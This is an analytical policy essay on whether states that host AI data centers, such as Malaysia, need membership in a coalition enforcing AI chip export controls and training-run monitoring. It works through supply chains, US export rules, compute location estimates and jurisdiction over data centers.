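# Data-center host states as members of a coalition on advanced AI

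## Chips, data centers and rented computing power

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors. The most powerful of these, advanced AI chips, fall under United States export controls. The supplier states are the few places, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, where firms design the chips, manufacture them or make their parts. The chips go into data centers, which can be built wherever there is enough electricity, and customers on other continents can rent them over a network. A data center's host state is the state where it is located.

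A coalition, meaning a group of states that agree on common rules for advanced AI and enforce them together, would obviously want the supplier states as members. It is much less obvious whether the coalition also needs the host states. That depends on who owns the machines, who rents them and whose law applies.

### From design to server

The NVIDIA H100 is a convenient chip to follow because its specifications are public and the United States has restricted its sale to China since August 2022. It is no longer the newest chip. NVIDIA, citing April 2026 benchmarks by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of running one open model at about $0.09 per million tokens (fragments of words) on an H100 and about $0.02 on the later B200.

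NVIDIA, a Californian company, designs the H100 chip but does not make it. It pays other companies to fabricate, package, assemble and test its products, which the *Business* section of its annual report calls a "fabless" strategy. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the H100. According to NVIDIA (2022), the chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon and is made with a TSMC process customised for NVIDIA. TSMC has suppliers too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists manufacturing equipment, design software, photomasks and light-sensitive chemicals among the inputs to chipmaking. A government that controls one of these inputs has some leverage over the chipmaker.

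The processor needs very fast memory beside it. NVIDIA buys memory from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. A packaging step joins the processor and the stacks of memory into one unit. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble the final products. A server with H100s typically holds four or eight of them.

NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the first buyer of a chip is often not the company that will use it. Each resale is an opportunity for diversion, the delivery of a controlled chip to an unauthorized user or country.

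### From server to rented chip

One H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so ten thousand can draw 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. The building that houses them must have that much power available, and its owner may have nothing to do with AI. The operator, which runs the data center or rents out its chips, may own the building or lease space in one.

The operator's customer is the cloud tenant, which rents chips and decides what to run on them. Many AI developers are tenants. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), model makers use its chips at cloud companies to develop, build and run their models. A tenancy can be enormous, or it can be smaller than one chip, since the operator can split a single H100 into as many as seven separate parts. The end customer is whoever uses the tenant's product, such as a bank whose staff put questions to a chatbot. One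 company can fill several of these roles, and a tenant can sublet to another tenant, which makes it harder to know who is using a chip.

Remote access is the use, over a network, of chips that stay in someone else's data center. For example, a property company in Malaysia might own a building that an American operator fills with H100 servers. A start-up in Singapore rents two thousand of the chips, builds a translation service on them and sells the service to a retailer in Germany. The chips stay in Malaysia, so after delivery customs officers have no goods to inspect. The physical arrangement would be the same if the renter were the subsidiary of a Chinese company that would have needed a license to buy the chips.

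### Training a model and running it

Tenants use the chips for two different jobs. The first, training, produces a model. The developer starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes text or other data through them. Software measures how far the output is from the target, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a large model, the developer divides the work among thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange partial results constantly, so they sit close together on very fast links. Within a server, an H100 can exchange data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes per second.

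Running a model, or "inference", means using the finished weights to answer requests. A single request may occupy one server for only a few seconds, but a popular service gets so many that running a model can also take a large number of chips. The operator can spread these chips over several sites because separate requests do not depend on each other.

Chips used for training need to be near each other, but neither training nor running a model requires chips near the customer. A tenant can upload its code and data, start the training run, monitor it from an office anywhere in the world and download the weights at the end. The download is small. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in roughly two minutes. Running a language model remotely is even easier, because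 the user sends a question and receives only a few kilobytes of text.

American regulators worry about both the training and the running of advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers United States export controls on chips, named the two together when it extended those controls to remote access in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

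### How United States export controls work

BIS belongs to the Department of Commerce and acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports from the United States, but also reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, such as a sale by one Malaysian company to the company next door. A license is the government's permission for one of these moves. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the chip and on some facts about the deal:

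- Where the chip is going. BIS sorts countries into groups with labels such as A:5 or D:1, and close partners are mostly in the A groups. China is in Country Group D:5. In October 2023 BIS extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which, as NVIDIA notes, took in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.
- Where the buyer has its headquarters. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license wherever the chips will be. Most restricted buyers (companies that United States rules bar from buying advanced AI chips without a license) fall under this heading.
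- Whether the buyer is on the Entity List. This is a list of named foreign companies and people whom the United States considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities against its interests. It grows in large steps: BIS added 140 companies in December 2024 alone.
- What the chip is for. An end-use control applies when the seller knows that the item will serve a particular purpose, even if the destination and the buyer would otherwise raise no problem.

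BIS may review license applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means that the applicant should expect a refusal. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved exports of NVIDIA's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to users in China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It attached conditions, including independent testing of the chips and a list of remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China stayed under the presumption of denial, so the company may have a better chance of getting the chips at home than abroad.

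An American company designs the H100, but a Taiwanese factory makes it, and a particular chip might go from Taiwan to a server maker to a data center without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad if they are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS maintained that advanced chip production requires American technology, software and tools. If so, the rule can reach almost any advanced AI chip that TSMC makes, including chips by designers with no American connection.

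According to *Out of Control*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, earlier versions of the rule applied only to products that the United States had identified as security risks, made with American technology and bound for particular destinations. In 2020 the government began to use the rule against named companies regardless of the product, so it could stop ordinary commerce between two foreign firms. The article treats this change as opening a Pandora's box. The claim of authority rests on technology that supplier states have and most host states lack.

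BIS also makes fabricators do some of the checking. A designer might lie about how powerful its chip is, and a fabricator cannot easily tell from the design file. So since January 2025, fabricators have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless an approved or authorized designer attests to its performance or its transistor count is low enough. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, well under half the H100's count. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways designers in some countries can overcome this presumption.

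### Total processing performance

BIS measures how powerful a chip is by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so if BIS used speed alone, the same chip's score would vary with the number format.

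The formal definition, in the February 2025 correction to that BIS rule, reads slightly differently:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

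For the server version of the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That number almost certainly assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed when the data contain zeros in a suitable pattern; in 2022 NVIDIA gave preliminary speeds of about 1,000 without it and 2,000 with it. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, so the advertised figure has to be halved first:

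- At 16 bits: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
- At 8 bits: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The two formats give the same score. The main threshold for an advanced AI chip is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is about 3.3 times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also qualifies if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. The halving affects how the H100 is classified under the case-by-case policy for China, which covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 that also stay under a limit on memory speed. The H100 meets both conditions, but without the halving its TPP would be calculated as 31,664, which would put it in the wrong class.

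### What a coalition might want

States could form a coalition on advanced AI for rather different purposes, and they would not all need the same members. Three goals are worth keeping apart:

1. Denying computing power to outsiders. Members would try to stop certain states or companies from getting large amounts of it, whether by purchase or by rent.
2. Monitoring large training runs. Members would want to know when somebody starts one, who it is and how many chips are involved, without necessarily stopping it.
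3. Verifying agreed limits. If states agreed, say, to cap the computing power that goes into one model, each would want evidence that the others were keeping to the cap, and the evidence would have to convince a government that expects to be cheated.

There is a decent argument that the suppliers alone are enough, at least for denying others access to advanced AI chips. Very few companies make and supply these chips, and the foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal authority over most of them. The controls are clearly having an effect. NVIDIA reported in early 2026 that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market, though it blamed Beijing's policies as well as Washington's.

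The suppliers are separate actors, however. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025) examines country by country, with South Korea and Taiwan among the cases, what chip controls American allies could impose under their own laws. Chips also come from other sources, since NVIDIA names Huawei among its competitors. BIS conceded in January 2025 that its controls had not entirely prevented diversion, and mentioned access to data centers around the world as one way Chinese organisations were seeking advanced chips.

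Monitoring and verification look harder to do from the supply side. A chip designer knows how many chips it sold and to whom, but not what a tenant does with them two years later. The data center's operator knows who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long. But even the operator may not see the work itself, because the H100 has a "confidential computing" mode that isolates a tenant's data and programs from everyone else on the machine. Somebody would have to collect the operator's records, check them and perhaps inspect the building, which stands on the host state's territory. Supplier states might get all of this by making it a condition of sale, or they might need the host state's agreement for some goals.

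## When a host state would be a necessary member

A coalition might welcome a host state's help without needing it. A host state is a necessary member only if the coalition cannot reach a stated goal without that state's agreement. The argument for giving it a seat, meaning membership with a say in the rules, has four premises:

1. Computing power that matters to the goal stands in the host state, or soon will.
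2. The coalition has to control how people use that computing power, as well as who makes and buys the chips.
3. The coalition cannot get this control without the host.
4. The host will cooperate only if it has a seat, so a condition attached to the sale of chips is not enough.

The argument needs all four. Whether it works can vary by host and, within the same host, by goal.

### What would refute the premises

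The premise about location would be false if nearly all the relevant chips were in supplier states. World totals are not enough to test this, because a host with a small share of the world's computing power may still have most of the computing power that worries the coalition. For example, Chinese labs rent clusters equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s (the number of H100 chips that would deliver the same performance), according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. That is about a third of the computing power they can use to train their most advanced models, though ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks some of the foreign sites with links to Chinese tenants, and about 94 percent of the capacity at those sites is in three places in Johor, a state in southern Malaysia.

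Control over production would be enough if suppliers could choose their buyers so well that the wrong customer never used their chips. They have not managed that so far. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips that they used remotely in Southeast Asia. But BIS already had the power to restrict such rentals through conditions on chip export licenses and had not historically used it, so the rentals don't show that suppliers were unable to control use.

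The coalition could also do without the host if other members had enough power over the operator. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in November 2026 after officials in the United States, Oracle's home state, expressed concern. Host states have power over operators too. The Oxford researcher Vili Lehdonvirta told TIME that if the infrastructure is on your territory, "you can enforce compliance". *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) adds that a government can more easily inspect and regulate a company that has sunk capital into the country than one that serves it from abroad, though it concedes that a host does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train there. Since a host and an operator's home state can both have power over the same data center, the coalition needs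 the host only for what it cannot get through the operator.

Even if the coalition needs a host's agreement, it may not have to offer a vote to get it. A seat would be unnecessary if host governments accepted conditions of sale and kept enforcing them even when this lost them business. Money or a guaranteed supply of chips might also be enough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that hosts could gain something like the leverage of oil exporters in OPEC, since losing even a single-digit share of the world's computing power would matter if a host could credibly take it offline. This comparison seems to overstate the hosts' leverage. Unlike oil in the ground, chips lose value as they age, and the hosts need foreign companies to replace them. Threatening to switch off the chips would also put little pressure on the coalition if its complaint is that the host rents them to the wrong people.

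### A test with numbers

What a host can charge for its agreement is a matter of bargaining, but whether the coalition needs that agreement depends mostly on quantities. The following test is only an illustration. It uses three of them:

- u is the computing power in the host that outsiders could use.
- s is the share of u that other members can cut off without the host.
- t is the amount that the coalition's goal tolerates.

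If the host refuses to help, outsiders keep u(1 − s). The host is therefore necessary if

u(1 − s) > t

or, rearranged, if s is less than 1 − t/u.

Suppose outsiders could rent 500,000 H100-equivalents in a host state, the coalition can tolerate 100,000, and American companies would drop these tenants if Washington told them to. If American companies operate 90 percent of the chips, 50,000 would remain available and the coalition could do without the host. If they operate 48 percent, 260,000 would remain and the coalition would need the host as a member. The host becomes necessary when the American share falls below 80 percent.

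The 48 percent is a real estimate, but it covers many host states together rather than any particular one. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, used public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 to catalogue 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing power. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 percent by value. The American share may be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the total value.

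Hosts also vary widely around the average. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment value that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator, and in 8 others Chinese companies did. The American share is only a rough guide to s, since a legal claim over a data center does not guarantee control of it. Companies may resist an order, or the host's law may forbid them to obey.

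Suppliers have some power over the remaining operators, but it works slowly because they can refuse future shipments while the chips already installed keep running. ChinaTalk explains that under the November 2026 rule, existing providers have ninety days to obtain a license and otherwise face restrictions on future exports. An operator that plans to expand will probably take this seriously, but one that is content with the chips it has might keep its tenants. The value of s therefore depends partly on operators' business plans, which outsiders can only guess at.

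Meanwhile u is growing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022. If the imaginary host matched that growth for one year and the coalition still tolerated only 100,000, the break-even value of s would rise from 80 to about 94 percent.

The weakest part of the test is t, because denial is usually a matter of degree. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the United States stops delays China's most advanced computing power by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. A host that leaves a tenth of the rented chips available would shorten that delay by about a month. Whether that makes the host "necessary" depends on how long a delay the coalition wants. A very strict coalition would need almost everyone. BIS, for instance,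 requires a license once a foreign data center gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. If t were 760 in the example, other members would have to cut off more than 99.8 percent of u to manage without the host.

### From denial to verification

Now suppose the goal is verification, and states have agreed to cap training at 10^27 operations per model (an invented number). The host is the same as before, but all three quantities change.

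For denial, u covered only the chips outsiders could use. A cap on training also applies to the members' own companies and the host's, so u now includes every advanced chip in the host country. Suppose this comes to 800,000 H100-equivalents.

Under a cap, s is now the share of chips that other members can check without the host, and they may be able to cut off far more than that. Washington only has to persuade an American operator to end a lease, but Beijing, for example, is unlikely to take Washington's word for what happened inside an American company's machines. Suppose the members can produce convincing evidence about half the chips, so s is 0.5.

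The tolerance t becomes the number of hidden chips that would be enough to break the cap. If a developer gets 40 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed, one chip performs about 6.2 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, and roughly 160,000 chips could reach the cap in that time. t is smaller when inspections are rare, because about 40,000 chips would be enough if the developer could keep them hidden for a year.

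With these numbers, 400,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, well above either value of t. The coalition could ignore the host when American companies ran 90 percent of the rentable chips. The same companies still run them, but the host is now a necessary member. It would be necessary even without the larger u, since half of the original 500,000 would also be too much.

An s of 0.5 may well be too optimistic. Epoch AI counts cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power a data center's computing equipment can draw, and its *Methodology* puts these estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But even with a perfect analysis of the building, Epoch AI sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use. Estimates for whole countries are worse. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8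 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, but expressed confidence in the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggling and poor knowledge of remote access.

Better technology for checking chips from a distance would raise s and could make the host unnecessary again. But the members would need convincing evidence about 80 percent of the 800,000 chips if a hidden training run could last 90 days, and about 95 percent if it could last a year.

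### When customers can move next door

The test so far leaves out other possible hosts. Tenants who lose access to chips in one country can try to rent in another, which makes the coalition's task harder.

In a hypothetical case with three neighbouring hosts, restricted buyers rent 300,000 H100-equivalents in the first, and each of the other two has 200,000 free. The coalition again tolerates 100,000. If the first host joins alone, its tenants move to the neighbours and rent as much as before. If one neighbour also joins, the tenants can still rent 200,000 in the other. The total falls below the limit only when all three have joined. The first host is therefore a necessary member, but its joining alone does not reduce the total.

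The result is different if each of the three hosts could offer restricted buyers only 60,000. Together they offer 180,000, which is too much. If one joins the coalition, the remaining 120,000 is still too much, but if two join, the remaining 60,000 is not. The coalition needs any two of the three, so no single host is a necessary member, but the hosts as a group are. A government in this position has a weak claim to a seat of its own, since the coalition can turn to its neighbours, and a much stronger claim if it bargains together with them.

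Southeast Asia seems to be a real case of displacement, or at least of the conditions for it. Chinese cloud companies and data-center operators are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at the same time, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of NVIDIA's H200 chips in their own data centers in the same three countries, according to a House of Representatives disclosure reported by ChinaTalk, and BIS returned the applications without action. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that about three-quarters of the foreign capacity that China uses remotely is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, so about a quarter is already elsewhere.

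The United States has responded by treating several hosts as a group. The November 2026 rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. This may limit displacement without the five governments' agreement, as long as the neighbours do not already have enough chips.

Tenants might even move to the United States. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centers there, and asks whether Chinese labs will start renting in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that the labs have preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. A move to Virginia would be a failure for a coalition that wants to deny the labs computing power, but it might help one that only wants to monitor their training runs.

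### Where the computing power is

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which limits how far the premise about location applies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that China had 14 percent that year and the European Union less than 5 percent. An October 2026 update in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives very similar figures, based on customs records and data on domestic production. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

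That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 18 percent would be about 3 million. This estimate is rough because the two figures do not cover exactly the same period, but it is many times the tolerance in any of the examples above. However, those chips are spread over many countries, some of which a coalition would want as members anyway. The 1.2 million that Chinese labs rent would be only about 7 percent of the world total, so a country's share of that total is a poor guide to whether it matters for denial.

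The location of chips also does not determine who uses them, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Nor does it determine who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If these companies own the chips in a host state, s should be fairly high for denial.

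Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped the countries where public cloud companies offer GPUs, processors such as the H100. "Compute North" countries have enough capacity to develop advanced AI. Those in the "Compute South" have chips mainly suited to running finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have none for hire. TIME, reporting on the research, said that only 30 countries have GPUs. A later Oxford analysis, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), found that 32 countries host the computing power needed to develop advanced AI.

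This census shows where a displaced tenant could go next. It lists only thirty countries, although the business can in principle operate anywhere, but that is still many for a coalition that has to win over every host with spare capacity. The census does not measure how much spare capacity each host has, and because it covers public clouds, it could miss a large data center that one tenant leases privately.

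Epoch AI's database is probably the best public source on individual sites. In late November 2026 it covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest were all American, led by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 megawatts. A few days earlier, the DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor had ranked fifth at 473 megawatts, but an update then put Meta's Prometheus site ahead of it. These rankings are provisional, and a big site outside the United States could easily be missing. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, and most of the sites in it are American.

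Figures for the future mix construction sites with press releases. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Even then plans can slip, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of a site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Announcements are worth much less. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists gigawatt-scale announcements in six countries:

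| Country | Announced capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 |
| India | 5 |
| South Korea | 4 |
| Canada | 3.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 |
| Brazil | 2.5 |

The total is almost 24 gigawatts, more than all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have today. Yet the same forecast assumes that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. If so, these hosts will have far more chips than they do now without gaining much, if any, share of the total. The number of chips matters more for denial than the share does, so it is fair to add "soon will" to the premise about location, provided the data centers get built.

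Less is known about China's plans. When Federal Reserve (2026) staff compared existing and planned clusters, they treated their figures for existing Chinese systems as a lower bound and left China out of the projections to 2030 because they had too little information.

### How long a large site takes to build or move

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure does not allow for delays from the war in Iran. A project counts as approved once it has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, so the estimates exclude the time spent finding a site. They also exclude the time from first operation to full capacity, which is roughly another year for a 100-megawatt data center.

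Individual projects vary even more. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its data center in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. In Mumbai, the company Colt took six years to open a smaller data center after buying the land. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites.

These times are for new construction, but moving an existing site would probably take about as long, because the operator needs a building and a power supply in the new country before it can plug in any servers. The servers, which make up most of a data center's cost, could be shipped at the end, though the shipment would count as a reexport and might need an American license. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value.

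A tenant can leave much faster than an operator can if someone else has spare chips. A small tenant will often find enough, but one that rents several hundred thousand chips may have to wait for a new data center. A single host's agreement could then give the coalition around two years, even if no neighbouring state joins. The delay will be shorter if the neighbours have already started building.

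## Who has legal power over a data center

A large data center takes about two years to replace, so it stays within reach of its host state's police and courts for at least that long. Other governments may also have claims on it. The company that runs the machines may be based in one country and the company that designed the chips in another, and either government might want a say in who rents the machines.

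### Territory, operator and chip vendor

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI Compute Sovereignty"), divide a country's "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

1. How much AI computing power stands on its territory.
2. The nationality of the companies that own the data centers.
3. The nationality of the vendors whose chips are inside.

The three levels describe how much a country depends on foreigners rather than its legal powers, but each corresponds fairly well to a legal basis for giving orders. The first matches the territorial principle, under which a state may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The second matches the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that governments invoke nationality less often than territory. At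 the third level, the United States relies on export law, including the foreign direct product rule for chips made abroad.

Hawkins and colleagues look at who owns the data center, but the owner may have no access to the servers inside. The operator's home state usually matters more than the owner's for identifying a tenant or cutting it off.

Few countries have more than the first level. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers examined nine public cloud companies and found 132 clusters of data centers with AI chips in 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had both the data centers and a domestically owned company running them. But all nine companies are American, Chinese or European, so no other country could have qualified, whatever its own companies had built.

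### A legal claim and the means to enforce it

A state may regulate what its companies do abroad, but it cannot enforce those rules in another country without that country's consent. Its officials cannot, for example, search a building or seize a server there unless the country agrees.

A government can sometimes obtain data stored abroad by putting pressure on a company at home. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the American CLOUD Act of 2018 allows law enforcement agencies to issue warrants for data held by American companies wherever the data center is. Officers don't have to travel, because the company has offices and bank accounts in the United States, where a court can punish it, and an employee can often copy the data over the network. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach.

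The CLOUD Act concerns data, so a warrant for a tenant's files does not let a government end the tenant's lease or count the chips in the building. Either would require another law, and counting the chips would probably also require someone on the site.

Richardson and colleagues say that whether a claim gives actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. Hosts, as well as distant governments, can lack operational sovereignty. A host may have full legal authority to inspect a cluster but employ nobody who can tell what the cluster is doing.

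### The study of 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues studied how often a foreign government has legal power over a data center outside the United States through its operator. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When the results were unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and recorded nothing directly from the AI summaries. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with a combined value of $360 billion.

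The wording of the question may have affected the sample, because a commercial data center that nobody describes as "sovereign" seems easier to miss than a government-backed one.

A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. The researchers used investment value as a proxy for computing power because chip counts are not public for most projects. This assumes that computing power is proportional to investment, which is reasonable for AI data centers, where most of the money goes on servers. The assumption is weaker for comparisons between countries, because construction and shipping costs differ and large buyers may get discounts.

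By this measure American companies operate the 48 percent mentioned earlier. The rest of the investment divides up as follows:

| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

The researchers conclude that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment value. That figure seems to combine the American share of 48 percent with the full Chinese share of 5 percent, most of which is in China, where Chinese companies are not foreign. Counting only the 1 percent that Chinese companies operate outside China would lower the foreign total to about 49 percent. However, if the projects with no identified operator resemble the rest, the American share alone would be about 75 percent.

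American operators are common in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East. Chinese operators are present in fewer countries, such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia have both. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa have more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so neither the American nor the Chinese government has an obvious company to contact about them.

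Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The United States might have a legal claim over roughly 76 percent of the world's data-center capacity, either because the data centers are on its territory or because their operators are American. This figure could be too high because little is public about data centers in China, which are less likely to have American operators. If the United States has no claim over data centers in China, Epoch AI's newer shares (72 percent in the United States and about 18 percent outside both countries) give about 81 percent. The two estimates are close, but both measure legal claims rather than control.

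The study lists other limits: it samples only publicly reported projects, some governments deliberately underreport theirs, and an entry may be a single building or a whole campus. The data are also about two years old, and AI data centers have grown so quickly since then that the shares for any host could now be quite different.

### What the host can do

According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, territorial jurisdiction is the most enforceable kind, and all states have it, including small ones. A host can use several powers that other governments would have to ask it for:

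- Enter and inspect. Officials can count servers, compare serial numbers with sales records and remove a chip for testing.
- Seize equipment. The host can take servers as evidence or as a penalty, or take over the whole site.
- Compel local records. The operator's home state may be able to get the operator's own files, but the landlord, the electricity company and the local reseller have useful records too.
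- Stop chips at customs. This works on the way in, and also on the way out if somebody tries to move the servers to another country.
- Cut the power. Chips are unusable without electricity or cooling, as Cruzes notes. This is a blunt measure because it affects every tenant in the building.
- Prosecute residents. A site manager or the director of a shell company is much easier to arrest at home than from abroad.

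Denying computing power to outsiders depends mostly on customs checks, local records and prosecutions, which can expose and deter chip diversion. The coalition needs to seize equipment or cut power only if an operator refuses to drop a tenant. Inspections help find undeclared chips, but a cooperative operator can end a rental without one.

The power to compel records is essential for monitoring. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that Norway already requires data-center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. They also suggest that a host with chips suitable for training could require audits of algorithms and data before a training run starts. The operator's home state could demand much of the same information, so the host matters less for monitoring if the home state is already in the coalition.

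Verification requires inspectors to enter data centers, because a suspicious rival will not accept written reports alone. Software alone may not be enough either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of monitoring, checking and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but it rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement and do not cover training, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, a government that could defeat these methods might well be able to falsify training records too.

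Inspectors would not have to examine every machine. Suppose that a data center declares 10,000 servers and secretly uses 5 percent of them to train a model over the agreed limit. If inspectors choose 60 servers at random and can recognise the forbidden work when they see it, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

Both conditions are hard to meet. Recognising the work may require access to the tenant's code, and choosing racks at random means that the inspectors, rather than the operator, decide which ones to open. The calculation covers only the declared site. To find an undeclared one, the coalition would want customs and electricity records for the whole country. The host has to permit all this, probably many times over several years, and it can stop cooperating at any point.

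### One data center and five governments

Suppose a Singaporean company operates 10,000 H100s in Johor through a Malaysian subsidiary. An American company designed the chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. A Chinese AI developer rents 4,000 of the chips, well over the roughly 760 at which the United States requires a license. Each government has a different connection to the arrangement, and in the table each is assumed to have the necessary powers under its own law.

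| Government | Connection | What it could order | What it could enforce without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Site | The subsidiary to admit inspectors, hand over records or disconnect the tenant | Nearly all of this, through police, courts and the power supply |
| Singapore | Operator | The parent company to report on the tenant or drop it | Penalties on the company and its directors in Singapore |
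| United States | Chip vendor | The operator to get a license or end the tenant's access | Loss of future chips, and sanctions on the operator |
| Taiwan | Chip factory | TSMC not to supply certain buyers | Controls on chips that are still in Taiwan |
| China | Tenant | The tenant to end the lease, move its work or share information | Penalties on the tenant's staff and assets in China |

Taiwan and China do not fit any of the three levels, since Taiwan is home to the chip manufacturer and China to the customer. Taiwan's influence mostly ends when the chips leave, while China's lasts as long as the lease but mainly concerns what the customer does.

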